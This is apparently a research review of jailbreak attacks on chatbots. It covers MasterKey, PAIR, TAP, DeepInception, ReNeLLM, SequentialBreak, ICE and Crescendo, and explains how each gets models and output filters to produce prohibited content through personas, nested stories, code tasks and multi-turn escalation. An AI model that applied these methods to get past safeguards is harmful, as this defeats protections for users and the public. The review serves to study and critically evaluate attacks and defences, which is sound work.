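OpenAI's chatbots told the user which policy a request had broken. Bard and Bing Chat only said that they couldn't help, so Deng and colleagues studied their response times instead. Longer replies take longer to generate, so the delay before a refusal roughly indicates how much the model had written before it was stopped. Both chatbots seemed to cut replies off partway, soon after objectionable text would have appeared, rather than reject messages on arrival. This suggests that an output filter checked the text as the model generated it.

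Deng and colleagues also concluded, on weaker evidence, that the filters relied partly on keywords. If so, two sets of timings should have matched, but in seven of eight comparisons they differed by more than chance would explain, usually by a second or two.

A prompt for Bard or Bing Chat therefore had to get the model to answer and keep the filter from recognising the answer. Deng and colleagues wrote one that combined a well-known persona, to get the answer, with instructions about the form of the reply, to get it past the filter. The prompt worked on all four chatbots. Deng and colleagues knew what each part was for, whereas users who added parts to DAN prompts seldom knew which ones mattered.

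### A model trained to write prompts

The researchers then trained a language model, Vicuna-13B, to produce such prompts automatically. They combined the existing prompts with their own and enlarged the collection by having ChatGPT reword them. They trained Vicuna first on these prompts and then on rewording prompts without changing their meaning. Finally, they tried Vicuna's prompts on the chatbots, gave each prompt one point for every success, and trained the model on examples of high-scoring and low-scoring prompts.

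In the test, MasterKey and three ordinary models rewrote each of the 85 prompts ten times. The table gives the percentage of messages that succeeded, averaged over the four question categories.

| Who rewrote the prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Bing Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one (existing prompts) | 21.1 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| Vicuna without the training | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
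| GPT-3.5 | 23.6 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 32.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| MasterKey | 43.7 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 21.6 |

MasterKey's average success rate, 21.58% against 7.33% for existing prompts, combines two different effects. MasterKey roughly doubled the success rate on OpenAI's models. On Bard and Bing Chat, it raised the rate from almost nothing to about 14%, while no other rewriter got much above 2%. Unlike the other rewriters, MasterKey had learned from material designed to get past the filters, so the large gain there may come more from that material than from any improvement in the role-play.

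Rewording without feedback achieved little. GPT-3.5 raised the average by less than two points, and untrained Vicuna lowered it, sometimes because it followed a prompt's instructions instead of rewriting them. This explains an apparent conflict with GPTFuzzer's results. The "Masterkey" attack that Yu, Lin and colleagues compared with GPTFuzzer did about as well as human-written templates, but it consisted of ChatGPT rewording one template five times, without the trained model.

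MasterKey's 21.58% also isn't directly comparable to GPTFuzzer's 90% and more, because they measure different things. Deng and colleagues report the share of all messages sent that succeeded, while Yu, Lin and colleagues' highest figures are the share of questions that at least one of five selected templates could get answered. Five independent tries with a 21.58% chance each would succeed at least once about 70% of the time, but MasterKey's tries were far from independent. Only 26% of its prompts ever succeeded, and a prompt that got past a chatbot at all did so for about four-fifths of the questions on average.

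### Where the steps are

The GPTFuzzer and MasterKey papers are sometimes cited as examples of elaborate or multi-step attacks, and loose use of the term "multi-step" encourages this. A survey, *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), illustrates its class of "multi-step sophisticated approaches" with a template tuned to make certain words more probable in the reply. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) sums up the earlier literature as "carefully crafted prompt sequences" and computationally intensive optimisation. Readers could easily and wrongly conclude that GPTFuzzer and MasterKey carry out their attacks over long conversations.

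Some of the human-written templates needed two turns. With the puzzle assistant, the player would first ask it to confirm that it was ready to play the retired editor, and would ask for tomorrow's word only after it confirmed. Yu, Lin and colleagues rewrote such templates to include the question in the first message, so that each test needed only one query. They granted that the original exchange might have helped the model understand its instructions, but they didn't measure the effect of removing it. The best one-turn template still worked on 99% of the questions on ChatGPT, so a preliminary turn can't have been necessary there.

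GPTFuzzer also left out templates that break the question into pieces, because someone would have to split each new question by hand. Its results are therefore not evidence for or against such attacks.

MasterKey's scores come from single messages too. The "10 rounds" of its first experiment are ten repetitions of the same message. The second experiment used ten rewrites of each of 85 prompts, with 20 questions, four chatbots and four rewriting models, which makes 272,000 combinations. Deng and colleagues report the same number of queries, or one message for each combination. They describe sending follow-up messages only after failures, when they asked the chatbots which rule the request had broken.

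GPTFuzzer and MasterKey both used many steps to find prompts, but the target model received each prompt in a single message. A prompt might still have layers, in the sense that it contained a persona, a scenario and instructions about the answer.

### PAIR: an attacker model that learns from refusals

Chao and colleagues' PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) does not need human-written templates, which GPTFuzzer uses as a starting stock and MasterKey uses as training data. PAIR's attacker model is given the prohibited request, a description of the task and a few example approaches, and it writes a prompt. The target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt failed, the attacker model is given the prompt, the reply and the score, and it writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt.

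Only the attacker model remembers the earlier exchanges. The target answers each prompt "without context or history". If the puzzle assistant refused the retired editor but talked freely about the history of crosswords, the attacker model could make its next character a historian, and the assistant would see only the message from the historian. Chao and colleagues list multi-turn conversations as future work.

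In tests on 100 prohibited requests, with at most 90 queries for each, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 73% with Gemini-Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4, but on only 4% with Llama-2 and 3% or less with two versions of Claude. A successful search on Vicuna took ten queries on average and about half a minute, and cost less than three cents. GCG used around 256,000 queries per request on Vicuna and succeeded on 56%.

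Chao and colleagues gave the attacker model three sets of instructions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. With Vicuna as the target, role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes. The attacker model thus did best with the same device that forum users had settled on, although its instructions and examples had steered it towards role-play.

PAIR was most likely to succeed on its first or second query, and further revisions helped less and less. In very long runs, the attacker model began to repeat itself and performance fell. Chao and colleagues therefore ran many short searches in parallel, each starting from scratch. So although its name suggests refinement, much of PAIR's success comes from making many varied attempts, and comparatively little from learning about the target over many revisions.

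The self-assessment made only a small difference. Removing it lowered success on Vicuna from 93% to 87%, while removing the examples lowered it to 76%. Success was 88% elsewhere in the paper with what appears to be the same standard set-up, so the six-point drop may be ordinary variation.

### TAP: several revisions at a time

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extended PAIR into a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes several revisions of a prompt, and a second model discards those that have drifted from the original request. The target answers the rest, and the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. PAIR is equivalent to TAP with one revision per round and no discarding.

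Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the share of requests on which each succeeded, with the average number of queries to the target in brackets.

| Target | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% (23) | 56% (38) |
| GPT-4 | 90% (29) | 60% (40) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% (23) | 44% (47) |
| GPT-4o | 94% (16) | 78% (40) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% (116) | 24% (55) |
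| Llama-2-7B | 4% (66) | 0% (60) |

TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on OpenAI's models and used fewer queries. On harder targets, though, TAP seems to have been allowed more queries. PAIR never succeeded on Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60 queries there, which suggests a limit of 60, while TAP averaged almost twice that on Claude 3 Opus. Some of TAP's lead on difficult requests may therefore come from the extra queries.

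Mehrotra and colleagues also removed TAP's two additions one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without discarding, success fell from 84% to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. Without branching, so that each round produced only one revision, success fell to 48%, even though they ran that version up to 40 times per request to compensate for its fewer attempts. This is better evidence for refinement than anything in the PAIR paper. Fresh starts did not make up for the loss of branching, so writing several revisions and building on the best does seem to help. The result covers 50 requests and one target, but a gap of 18 requests is unlikely to be due to chance.

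Mehrotra and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with an output filter, Llama Guard, a model trained to classify replies as safe or unsafe. TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests, while PAIR's success rate fell to 39%. A search that receives a refusal whenever the filter blocks a reply can look for prompts that get past both the model and the filter.

### Comparing the programs

TAP and PAIR rarely succeeded against Llama-2, the model on which GPTFuzzer reported its most impressive results. Human templates may well be a much better starting point than none, but these results don't establish that because the judges, questions and budgets all differed. Chao and colleagues deliberately chose a strict judge. In their tests, it wrongly counted 7% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 47% of successful ones.

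*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) came closer to a fair test. Takemoto regarded PAIR's instructions to its attacker model as highly complex and wanted to know whether a simpler method would work. The study used the same 390 questions that Shen and colleagues had written and gave each method 24 or 25 attempts per question. It also included a comparison that most papers lack, sending the plain question to the model 25 times.

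On GPT-3.5, repeating the questions without a jailbreak got answers to 34% of them, compared with 51% for a set of 24 human-written jailbreaks and 73% for PAIR. On GPT-4, repetition got answers to 47% and PAIR to 85%, but the human-written jailbreaks to only 35%, so by late 2023 these well-known prompts worked less well than using no jailbreak. Takemoto's method, which asks the target model to reword the question in milder terms, matched or beat PAIR on both models.

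Any search therefore succeeds partly because it makes many attempts, especially on questions that a model sometimes answers anyway. The search's own contribution is clearer in the categories that GPT-3.5 refused most firmly. On questions about fraud, 25 plain requests never got an answer, the human prompts worked on 7%, and PAIR worked on 60%.

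## Stories within stories and tasks within tasks

Programs such as GPTFuzzer and PAIR find a working prompt by trying many. In November 2023, two research groups relied more on the structure of the prompt. In *DeepInception*, Li, Zhou and colleagues asked the target model for a story whose characters make up stories of their own. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues introduced ReNeLLM, a method that rewords the prohibited request and places it inside an ordinary task, such as completing a piece of code.

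### Fiction inside fiction

A persona like DAN is a single layer of fiction. DeepInception has the model write a scene with several characters, each of whom creates a further scene with its own characters, and so on. The characters at each level contribute something towards the user's request, which the user never puts to the model directly. The template is fixed, so the attack doesn't need a second model to write its prompts.

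A player might ask the puzzle assistant for a story about a puzzle editor who is writing a novel. In the novel, a librarian stages a play about a crossword club, and characters at every level discuss what tomorrow's word could be. The assistant has to write much harmless material before it gets near the solution, and by then the speaker is a character in the play, three layers of fiction deep.

Li and colleagues explain the attack with a formula. Let H be the prohibited text and H' the framing text around it, here the story. The probability that the model writes both is

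p(H, H' | prompt) = p(H' | prompt) × p(H | H', prompt)

The model first has to write the story, and then write the prohibited text with the story already in its context.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives the prohibited text 1% of the time when a user asks for it directly. When the user asks for a story instead, the model writes a suitable one 80% of the time, and half of those stories go on to include the prohibited text. Asking for a story therefore produces the text 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), forty times as often as asking directly.

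The formula can't explain this gain, because it is a basic rule of probability that holds for any two pieces of text, even when H' is a refusal. The gain comes entirely from the invented 0.5. If the story made no difference and the model still wrote the prohibited text only 1% of the time, the product would be 0.008, slightly worse than asking directly. Li and colleagues therefore need a separate reason why the story would make the prohibited text likely.

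The formula also doesn't imply that more layers are better, because the model has to write framing text for each one, which multiplies the total by another factor of at most 1. If the model also writes a second layer successfully 80% of the time, the chance of the prohibited text given both layers has to rise from 0.5 to 0.625 to keep the total at 0.4.

### The comparison with Milgram

Li and colleagues explain this by analogy with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, published in 1963. An experimenter told participants to punish a learner's wrong answers with electric shocks of increasing strength, and 65% were willing to give dangerous shocks. In the analogy, the attacker is the experimenter, the model is the participant and the story is the learner. They suggest that nested instructions put the model into a state of "self-loss", in which it follows orders without considering the harm.

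The analogy with Milgram's experiment is weak. Milgram's experimenter had authority and kept pressing people who hesitated, whereas DeepInception is one message from an ordinary user. Milgram also led participants to believe the shocks were real, while DeepInception tells the model to write fiction. The paper's experiments vary the scenes, characters and layers but not how much authority the prompt claims, so they don't test whether obedience is why the attack works.

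An appendix to the paper offers a simpler explanation. Models learn from a lot of writing in which characters do terrible things, so they may treat a crime in a story as part of the plot. This is close to the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues had proposed, and it doesn't assume that the model resembles a person under pressure.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure the second part of their formula. They took prohibited text that another model had written and calculated its perplexity for Llama-2 after different openings. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. The text had lower perplexity after a DeepInception story than after Llama-2's reply to the plain request. However, those replies were all refusals, while many of the stories already contained relevant material, and prohibited text will be more predictable after related text than after a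 refusal. The measurement supports the idea that a partial answer makes a fuller one more likely, but it can't show that nesting was the cause.

### Reading DeepInception's scores

DeepInception's results look like success rates but aren't. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 score each reply from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for full compliance, and reported the average as a percentage. The figures fit a simple division by five, which makes 20% the lowest possible result. Many entries are exactly 20.0%, including several for attacks that evidently failed every time. (A few entries in a separate test of follow-up questions are lower, including some zeros, so the conversion may not have been the same everywhere.)

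The table gives results on a subset of AdvBench. The safety reminder is a short added instruction to behave responsibly.

| Target | DeepInception | As a score out of 5 | DeepInception with safety reminder | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 71.2% | 3.56 | 66.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-2 | 42.8% | 2.14 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 2.78 | 60.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 2.08 | 21.6% | 20.0% |
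| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 2.32 | 20.8% | 34.0% |

The 41.6% on GPT-4 is an average score of 2.08 out of 5. GPT-4 might have fully answered about 27% of the requests and refused the rest, or it might have scored 2 on almost all of them, a score meant for warnings or general information with nothing objectionable in it. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, which would have very different implications for safety.

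PAIR's 20.0% on GPT-4 implies that it failed on every request. This is hard to reconcile with its success rate on GPT-4 in other papers, which Chao and colleagues reported as 48% and Mehrotra and colleagues as 60%. The versions of GPT-4 and the query budgets may have differed, but PAIR seems to have been an unusually weak baseline in this comparison.

When one instruction was added as a safety reminder, DeepInception's result on GPT-4 fell to 21.6%, an average score of 1.08 out of 5. Any reply that isn't a refusal scores at least 2, so at most 8% of the replies were not refusals. Li and colleagues conclude that the reminder "fails to protect LLMs in general". It did fail on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but it stopped the attack almost completely on Llama-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

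They also tested newer models on a second set of requests, Jailbench. DeepInception scored 21.6% on the smaller of two Llama-3 models and 22.8% on both the larger one and GPT-4o. By the same reasoning, at least 86% of the replies were refusals. DeepInception scored only 22.2% on GPT-3.5 and 22.6% on GPT-4 with the same set, far below its AdvBench results on those models, so the choice of requests, or some change in the grading, mattered more than the age of the model. PAP, an attack that rewrites requests as persuasive appeals, scored higher than DeepInception on all five models, at 28.8% to 32.2%. AutoInception, which continues a DeepInception story with follow-up questions from an attacker model, also scored higher on all five, but it is a multi-turn attack.

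Stories also create a problem for judges. Li and colleagues passed the replies through two output filters, and Llama Guard classed 96.9% of GPT-4's as safe. Even among replies with the judge's top score of 5, both filters passed all of GPT-4's and 90% of GPT-3.5's. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack gets past filters, but the judge may instead have given top marks to stories with little real information in them. Human grading of the same replies would have helped settle whether the judge or the filters were wrong.

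### Whether depth helped

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers and found that several layers generally produced more harmful replies than one. With too many layers, the model's replies sometimes strayed from the original request. On Llama-2, they found that combining a fictional scene with layers worked better than using either alone.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of depth. Each layer in DeepInception adds a step towards the answer, so adding layers also makes the requested answer longer and fuller, which a judge is likely to score higher. When Li and colleagues compared the full template with cut-down versions, they removed some of its requests for specific content along with the layers. A clean test would have kept the wording and the number of scenes the same, and compared nested scenes with scenes placed side by side. The results show that the full template works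 better than the cut-down versions, but the extra content could account for the difference.

### A request inside a task

ReNeLLM inserts a harmful request into one of three tasks with blanks to fill: completing code, filling in a table or continuing a text. Two of the three involve no fiction. Before the request is inserted, a language model rewords it with a random selection from six methods, such as shortening it, misspelling words or translating part of it, and a judge model checks that it is still harmful. If the target model doesn't comply, the program starts again with another random selection. Although the search runs over many rounds, the prompts it finds have only one layer around the request.

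A player using this approach might give the puzzle assistant a half-finished table of the week's words, with the heading "solution" misspelt and tomorrow's row blank, and ask it to fill in the gaps.

Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected the training data to contain many examples of them and models to tend to complete them. They searched for prompts that worked on Claude 2, then tried those prompts on other models. The table shows how often each version succeeded on the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4.

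| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Misspelling only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Code task only | 95.4% | 14.8% | 62.3% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Code task with misspelling | 90.2% | 37.5% | 85.2% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| Full ReNeLLM, one prompt | 86.9% | 58.9% | 90.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
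| Full ReNeLLM, best of six prompts | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Misspelling alone achieved nothing. On GPT-3.5, the code task was enough by itself, and everything Ding and colleagues added to it lowered the success rate. On Llama-2, neither worked alone, but together they succeeded on more than a fifth of the requests. This is much clearer evidence than DeepInception's that two techniques can work together when neither works alone, although the combination places the request inside only one task.

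The further rise with the full method is harder to interpret. That method uses more kinds of rewording and all three tasks, but it also searches for prompts that work and keeps them, so some of the increase comes from selection. Repetition also accounts for much of the best-of-six figures. If each try had an independent 58.9% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 99.5% of the time. The actual result on GPT-4 was slightly lower, at 96%.

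### Attention and recognition

To explain the results, Ding and colleagues estimated how much each word of a prompt influenced the model. In the plain request, most of the influence came from the instruction and the word that made it harmful. Rewording the request spread the influence across more words, and placing the request inside a task moved much of the influence to the words describing the task. They infer that the model then prioritized being useful over being safe.

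The paper illustrates this shift with variants of one request. In a longer prompt, the influence is divided among more words, so some spreading would probably happen even if it had nothing to do with safety. A comparison with nested prompts that the model refused would have been more informative.

In another experiment, Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify ReNeLLM prompts as harmful or harmless, and it labeled about 89% of them harmful. Yet GPT-4 had complied with 58.9% of such prompts when it received them as tasks. It could recognize the purpose of most of these prompts when asked, but evidently didn't apply that ability while completing the tasks. GPT-3.5 labeled only about 18% harmful, so the disguise may have hidden the harmful purpose from that weaker model.

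Instructions about priorities had a large effect on GPT-4 too. It complied with 74.7% of a set of successful ReNeLLM prompts when told to be useful, 48.4% when told to be both safe and useful, and 4.9% when told to put safety first. GPT-3.5 still complied with 82.1% when told to put safety first, but with only 3.3% when Ding and colleagues also reminded it to examine the request. These results resemble those for DeepInception with a safety reminder. They don't measure how many harmless requests the models would have refused under the same instructions. Li and colleagues found that another defence, which adds examples of refusals, made models refuse ordinary requests for stories.

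Training was a less general remedy. Ding and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model to refuse harmful requests hidden in code tasks. The table task's success rate then fell from 100% to zero, probably because the two tasks are similar, but text continuation still worked 88.1% of the time. This is what mismatched generalisation would predict.

### A request among other requests

Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2024), in *SequentialBreak*, put the prohibited request into a series of harmless ones within a single message. The series may be a list of questions, a dialogue to complete or the levels of a game. The items are mostly side by side, although the paper describes them as nested. The player might send the puzzle assistant a quiz about word games, with one question in the middle whose answer requires tomorrow's word.

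The experiment tested six templates on 100 requests, with one message per request. On GPT-4o, the templates succeeded on 84% to 99% of the requests, according to a GPT-4o judge. Results on other models were similar, except that one template reached 35% on Llama-3 and another reached 34% on Vicuna.

Saiem and colleagues also retested the older attacks. With one query, DeepInception succeeded on 92% of the requests with Vicuna, 36% with GPT-4o and 8% with Llama-3. With up to three queries, ReNeLLM succeeded on 92%, 81% and 48%, respectively. DeepInception's 36% on GPT-4o is well above the highest rate consistent with Li and colleagues' own Jailbench scores, so the judges or requests must have differed considerably. For their own attack, Saiem and colleagues gave the judge only the answer to the prohibited item, without the harmless answers around it, which may have made its successes easier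 to recognise.

In a smaller experiment on a question DeepInception left open, Saiem and colleagues lengthened one of the game templates from three levels to seven. The attack's success rate rose from 57% to 78% on Llama-3 and from 65% to 94% on Gemma-2, a small model from Google. The levels follow one another and are not nested, so at least in this template, the added material helped without any added depth.

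They also moved the request to different positions in the series. On Llama-3, it succeeded 2% of the time in first place, 59% in second, and between 59% and 80% from there on. A model answers such a series in order, so when the request comes first, the model has not yet written any harmless answers. This fits the idea behind Li and colleagues' formula, that suitable text already in the reply makes the prohibited text more likely. However, this result comes from one template on one model, and on Gemma-2 the request succeeded 76% of the time in first place.

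### A request as a reasoning puzzle

*Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies nesting at the level of the sentence. Its method, ICE, splits a request into nested pieces, replaces them with placeholders, and asks the model to reassemble and answer the request as a reasoning exercise. It also adds related words to further hide the request's purpose. Cui and colleagues suspected that nested tasks succeed because models are poor at multi-step reasoning, and that more steps would therefore work better.

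With one query per request, ICE succeeded on 72.6% of AdvBench with GPT-4, 83.2% with Claude 2 and 63.0% with Llama-2, according to an automatic judge. The paper compares these with ReNeLLM's 58.9%, 69.6% and 51.2%. Its figures for ReNeLLM and every other rival attack are identical to those Ding and colleagues had published, so Cui and colleagues evidently copied them instead of rerunning the attacks. Because the judge had changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the Llama-2 model from the 7-billion-parameter version to the 13-billion one, the comparison doesn't establish that ICE outperforms ReNeLLM, though it may.

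Cui and colleagues had human experts check the replies to a second set of 319 requests. On GPT-4o, the automatic method counted 98% as successes, while the experts counted 75%. The gap was 9 points on GPT-3.5 and 11 on Claude 3. If automatic judges overcount by similar amounts elsewhere, many of the highest success rates for nested prompts are too high, though still far above those for plain requests.

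The paper doesn't vary the number of reasoning steps, so the claim that more steps help the attack remains a hypothesis. Its results also suggest that poor reasoning can protect a model, because the model must be able to solve the puzzle for the attack to work. In a related test, the model only had to reassemble and repeat a harmful sentence. GPT-3.5 did so 53% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. In 93% of GPT-3.5's failures, it had reassembled only part of the sentence.

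### Newer models

Cui and colleagues left open how models trained to reason at length before answering would respond to nested tasks, but thought they might detect the intent. In *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence. They ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using requests from HarmBench. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, 66.6%.

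Its results varied enormously between the more recent models:

| Target | ReNeLLM | Average of all 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.5% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.0% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.0% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.0% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.5% | 61.6% |

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, resisted most of the attacks well. PAIR succeeded on only 16.5% of requests and GPTFuzzer on 9%, but ReNeLLM succeeded on 68.5%, the highest rate of any attack on the model. ReNeLLM was also the most successful attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ability to reason about a request was evidently not enough to stop a nested task. However, ReNeLLM never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max, although several simpler attacks did, so a model can resist this attack and still be vulnerable to others.

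Xu and colleagues also rated ReNeLLM the least stable of the 13. They generated ten prompts for each of twelve questions and measured how much the outcomes varied. ReNeLLM's scores are what one would expect if, for every question, some of the ten prompts worked and others failed. An attacker therefore can't rely on any single ReNeLLM prompt, but a few tries will often be enough, as the best-of-six results suggested.

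The benchmark lists DeepInception without testing it, and tests of newer models often include no nested prompts. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks on two small open models, including one from the Qwen3.5 series, and concluded that a model's reliability in refusing plain requests poorly predicts how well it withstands jailbreaks. *aiXamine* (2026) covers larger commercial models but uses PAIR and two collections of other attacks. On its 100-point robustness scale, Gemini 3 scored 95 on one collection, Jailbroken, but only 20 on PAIR. GPT-5 scored 99 and 75, and Claude 4.5 scored above 95 on both. If nested prompts follow the same pattern, a fixed template like DeepInception would rarely work on these models, while a method like ReNeLLM, which rewords the request and tries again, would have a better chance on some of them.

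## Attacks spread over several turns of conversation

A nested prompt usually has to contain the prohibited request, even when it is buried deep in a story or table. In a conversation, the attacker can leave the request unstated and refer instead to something the model has just written. Researchers took time to arrive at this method, and an early paper on a "multi-step" attack, from April 2023, used almost no real conversation.

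### A conversation written in advance

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT would reveal personal details from its training data by giving it people's names and asking for their email addresses and phone numbers. (A different Li and colleagues wrote DeepInception.) Most of the names came from the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages from some 150 of the company's employees. The others were computer science professors whose universities publish their contact details.

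ChatGPT almost never answered a direct question, so the researchers gave it a short transcript instead. In the transcript, a user enters a known role-play jailbreak, ChatGPT accepts the role, and the user asks for the address, adding that ChatGPT may guess if it doesn't know. The researchers wrote the whole transcript, including ChatGPT's acceptance, and ChatGPT wrote only the answer. A player could do the same to the newspaper's puzzle assistant by sending a transcript in which it has already agreed to play the retired editor and is then asked for tomorrow's word.

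The term "multi-step" came from a different technique, telling a model to think step by step to get better answers. The ordinary jailbreak the researchers used for comparison contained more conversation, because they sent ChatGPT the role-play prompt, kept its real reply and then asked their question. The table shows how many details each method recovered correctly.

| Details sought | Direct question | Role-play with ChatGPT's real reply | Role-play with an invented reply and an invitation to guess |
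|---|---|---|---|
| 88 Enron email addresses | 0 | 26 | 37 |
| 100 addresses outside Enron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 professors' email addresses | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 350 phone numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the researchers generated five answers for each Enron name and took the most common, the attack recovered 52 of the 88 addresses. But they acknowledge that most of these addresses follow a simple pattern of first name and last name, so a model could guess them without having memorised any. For the 50 professors, the invented transcript got ChatGPT to give an address for 48, compared with 10 for the ordinary jailbreak, but only two were correct in each case. Because the attack added both an invented reply and an invitation to guess, the results can't show which made the difference.

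Microsoft's New Bing, which could search the web, gave the correct address for 47 of the 50 professors when asked directly, without a jailbreak.

### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that opens with a harmless question related to the attacker's goal and moves towards that goal in small steps, each referring to the reply the model has just written. The paper's title is an example of such a step, since "that" refers to the model's previous reply.

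A player might ask the puzzle assistant how editors choose words for particular dates. The assistant mentions a few approaches, including marking an anniversary. The player asks for more detail about that approach, then for a clue of that kind for tomorrow's date, then for an easier version, and finally asks the assistant to fill in the squares. The last message mentions neither tomorrow nor the solution, so a filter that checked only that message would have no reason to block it.

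Russinovich and colleagues first tried the attack by hand on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They set ten tasks, ranging from instructions for making an illegal drug to a profanity-filled rant about inflation, and made up to four attempts at each. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. In two of these, a filter on Google's Gemini service blocked the finished reply, but the researchers counted a success because the attack worked on the same model without the filter.

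In most attempts, they edited any message that the model refused and sent it again. This removed the refusal from the text that the model had to continue.

### The automated version

The researchers then wrote a program, Crescendomation, that uses GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4 receives a description of the attack and some successful examples, and it writes each new question based on the target's last reply and a judge's score. If the target refuses, the program deletes the question from the conversation and tries another, but keeps a record of what failed. Each run has up to ten turns.

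GPT-4 was also the judge, and it sometimes rated a reply as having done what the request asked but still didn't mark it as a success because the content broke safety rules. The researchers added a second GPT-4 judge to catch these contradictions and checked the highest-scoring replies by hand.

They compared the program with four other attacks on 50 requests from AdvBench. PAIR searches for a single prompt. The Many-Shot Jailbreak fills a single prompt with about a hundred invented examples of compliance. The Contextual Interaction Attack uses a conversation whose questions are all written beforehand. Chain of Attack, described below, adjusts its questions during the conversation. The table gives the average success rate per attempt and, in brackets, the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

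| Attack | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% (98%) | 82.6% (100%) |
| PAIR | 40.0% (76%) | 33.0% (80%) |
| Many-Shot Jailbreak | 37.0% (86%) | 35.4% (88%) |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% (82%) | 42.4% (92%) |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% (22%) | 24.0% (24%) |

Crescendo did best on both measures. The paper reports a lead of 29% to 61% on GPT-4 and 49% to 71% on Gemini Pro, but these figures are the gap as a share of Crescendo's own rate. In percentage points, the lead was 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro.

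Allowing ten attempts per request also greatly helped the other methods. On GPT-4, the Many-Shot Jailbreak worked in barely a third of attempts but succeeded at least once on 86% of requests. It may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to rebuild it from its description with different examples. Chain of Attack had only one result per request, so its two figures are identical and its bracketed figures aren't comparable with the others. On 100 requests from HarmBench, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 91% and the Many-Shot Jailbreak on 70%.

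Many of Crescendo's conversations were short. In a further test of 15 tasks on five models, the researchers recorded the fewest turns any run needed for each combination of task and model. One turn was enough in 13 of the 75 combinations, mostly for tasks involving political or medical misinformation. The hardest task, an explicit sex scene, took ten turns on Claude 3, and the attack never succeeded at it on GPT-3.5 or Llama-2.

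### Whether the model's own replies matter

Russinovich and colleagues argue that Crescendo works because a model tends to continue patterns in recent text, especially text it has written itself. They examined this on Llama-2 70B with a short, mild example in which the user asks for a history of English swearing, then a history of one swearword, then a paragraph using "it", meaning that swearword. They removed or changed some of the messages and measured how likely the model was to begin its next reply with "Sure", which usually led to compliance, and how likely it was to begin with "I", which usually led to a refusal.

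| Conversation | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of swearing, history of the word, paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| The same three requests, but the last one names the word | Under 1% |

The opening request, which nobody would find objectionable, and the wording of the last request both had very large effects. When the user named the swearword instead of calling it "it", the model almost certainly refused, even though its own replies were still in the conversation. Those replies were therefore not enough on their own, and part of Crescendo's advantage must come from the user not naming the objectionable content.

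The best evidence on the effect of the model's own replies comes from a test in which researchers kept the user's messages the same and restored the model's last reply one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose as the reply grew. It still reached 100% when they removed the most influential sentence and repeated the test, so the effect didn't depend on any particular sentence. The test used one example on one model and concerned a swearword, so the result may not hold for requests that models refuse more firmly.

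It also leaves open whether the model has to write the text itself. In another test on the same model, the researchers wrote increasingly angry sentences themselves, and these also made an expletive more likely. A fair comparison would test the same text twice, once as the model's reply and once as part of the user's message.

A transfer experiment gives some indirect support to the idea that replies matter. The researchers reused the questions that had succeeded on one model, unchanged, on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The questions still worked for most tasks, but less often than questions written for the model under attack, and almost never on the two hardest tasks. Some of the reused questions referred to things that only the original model had said.

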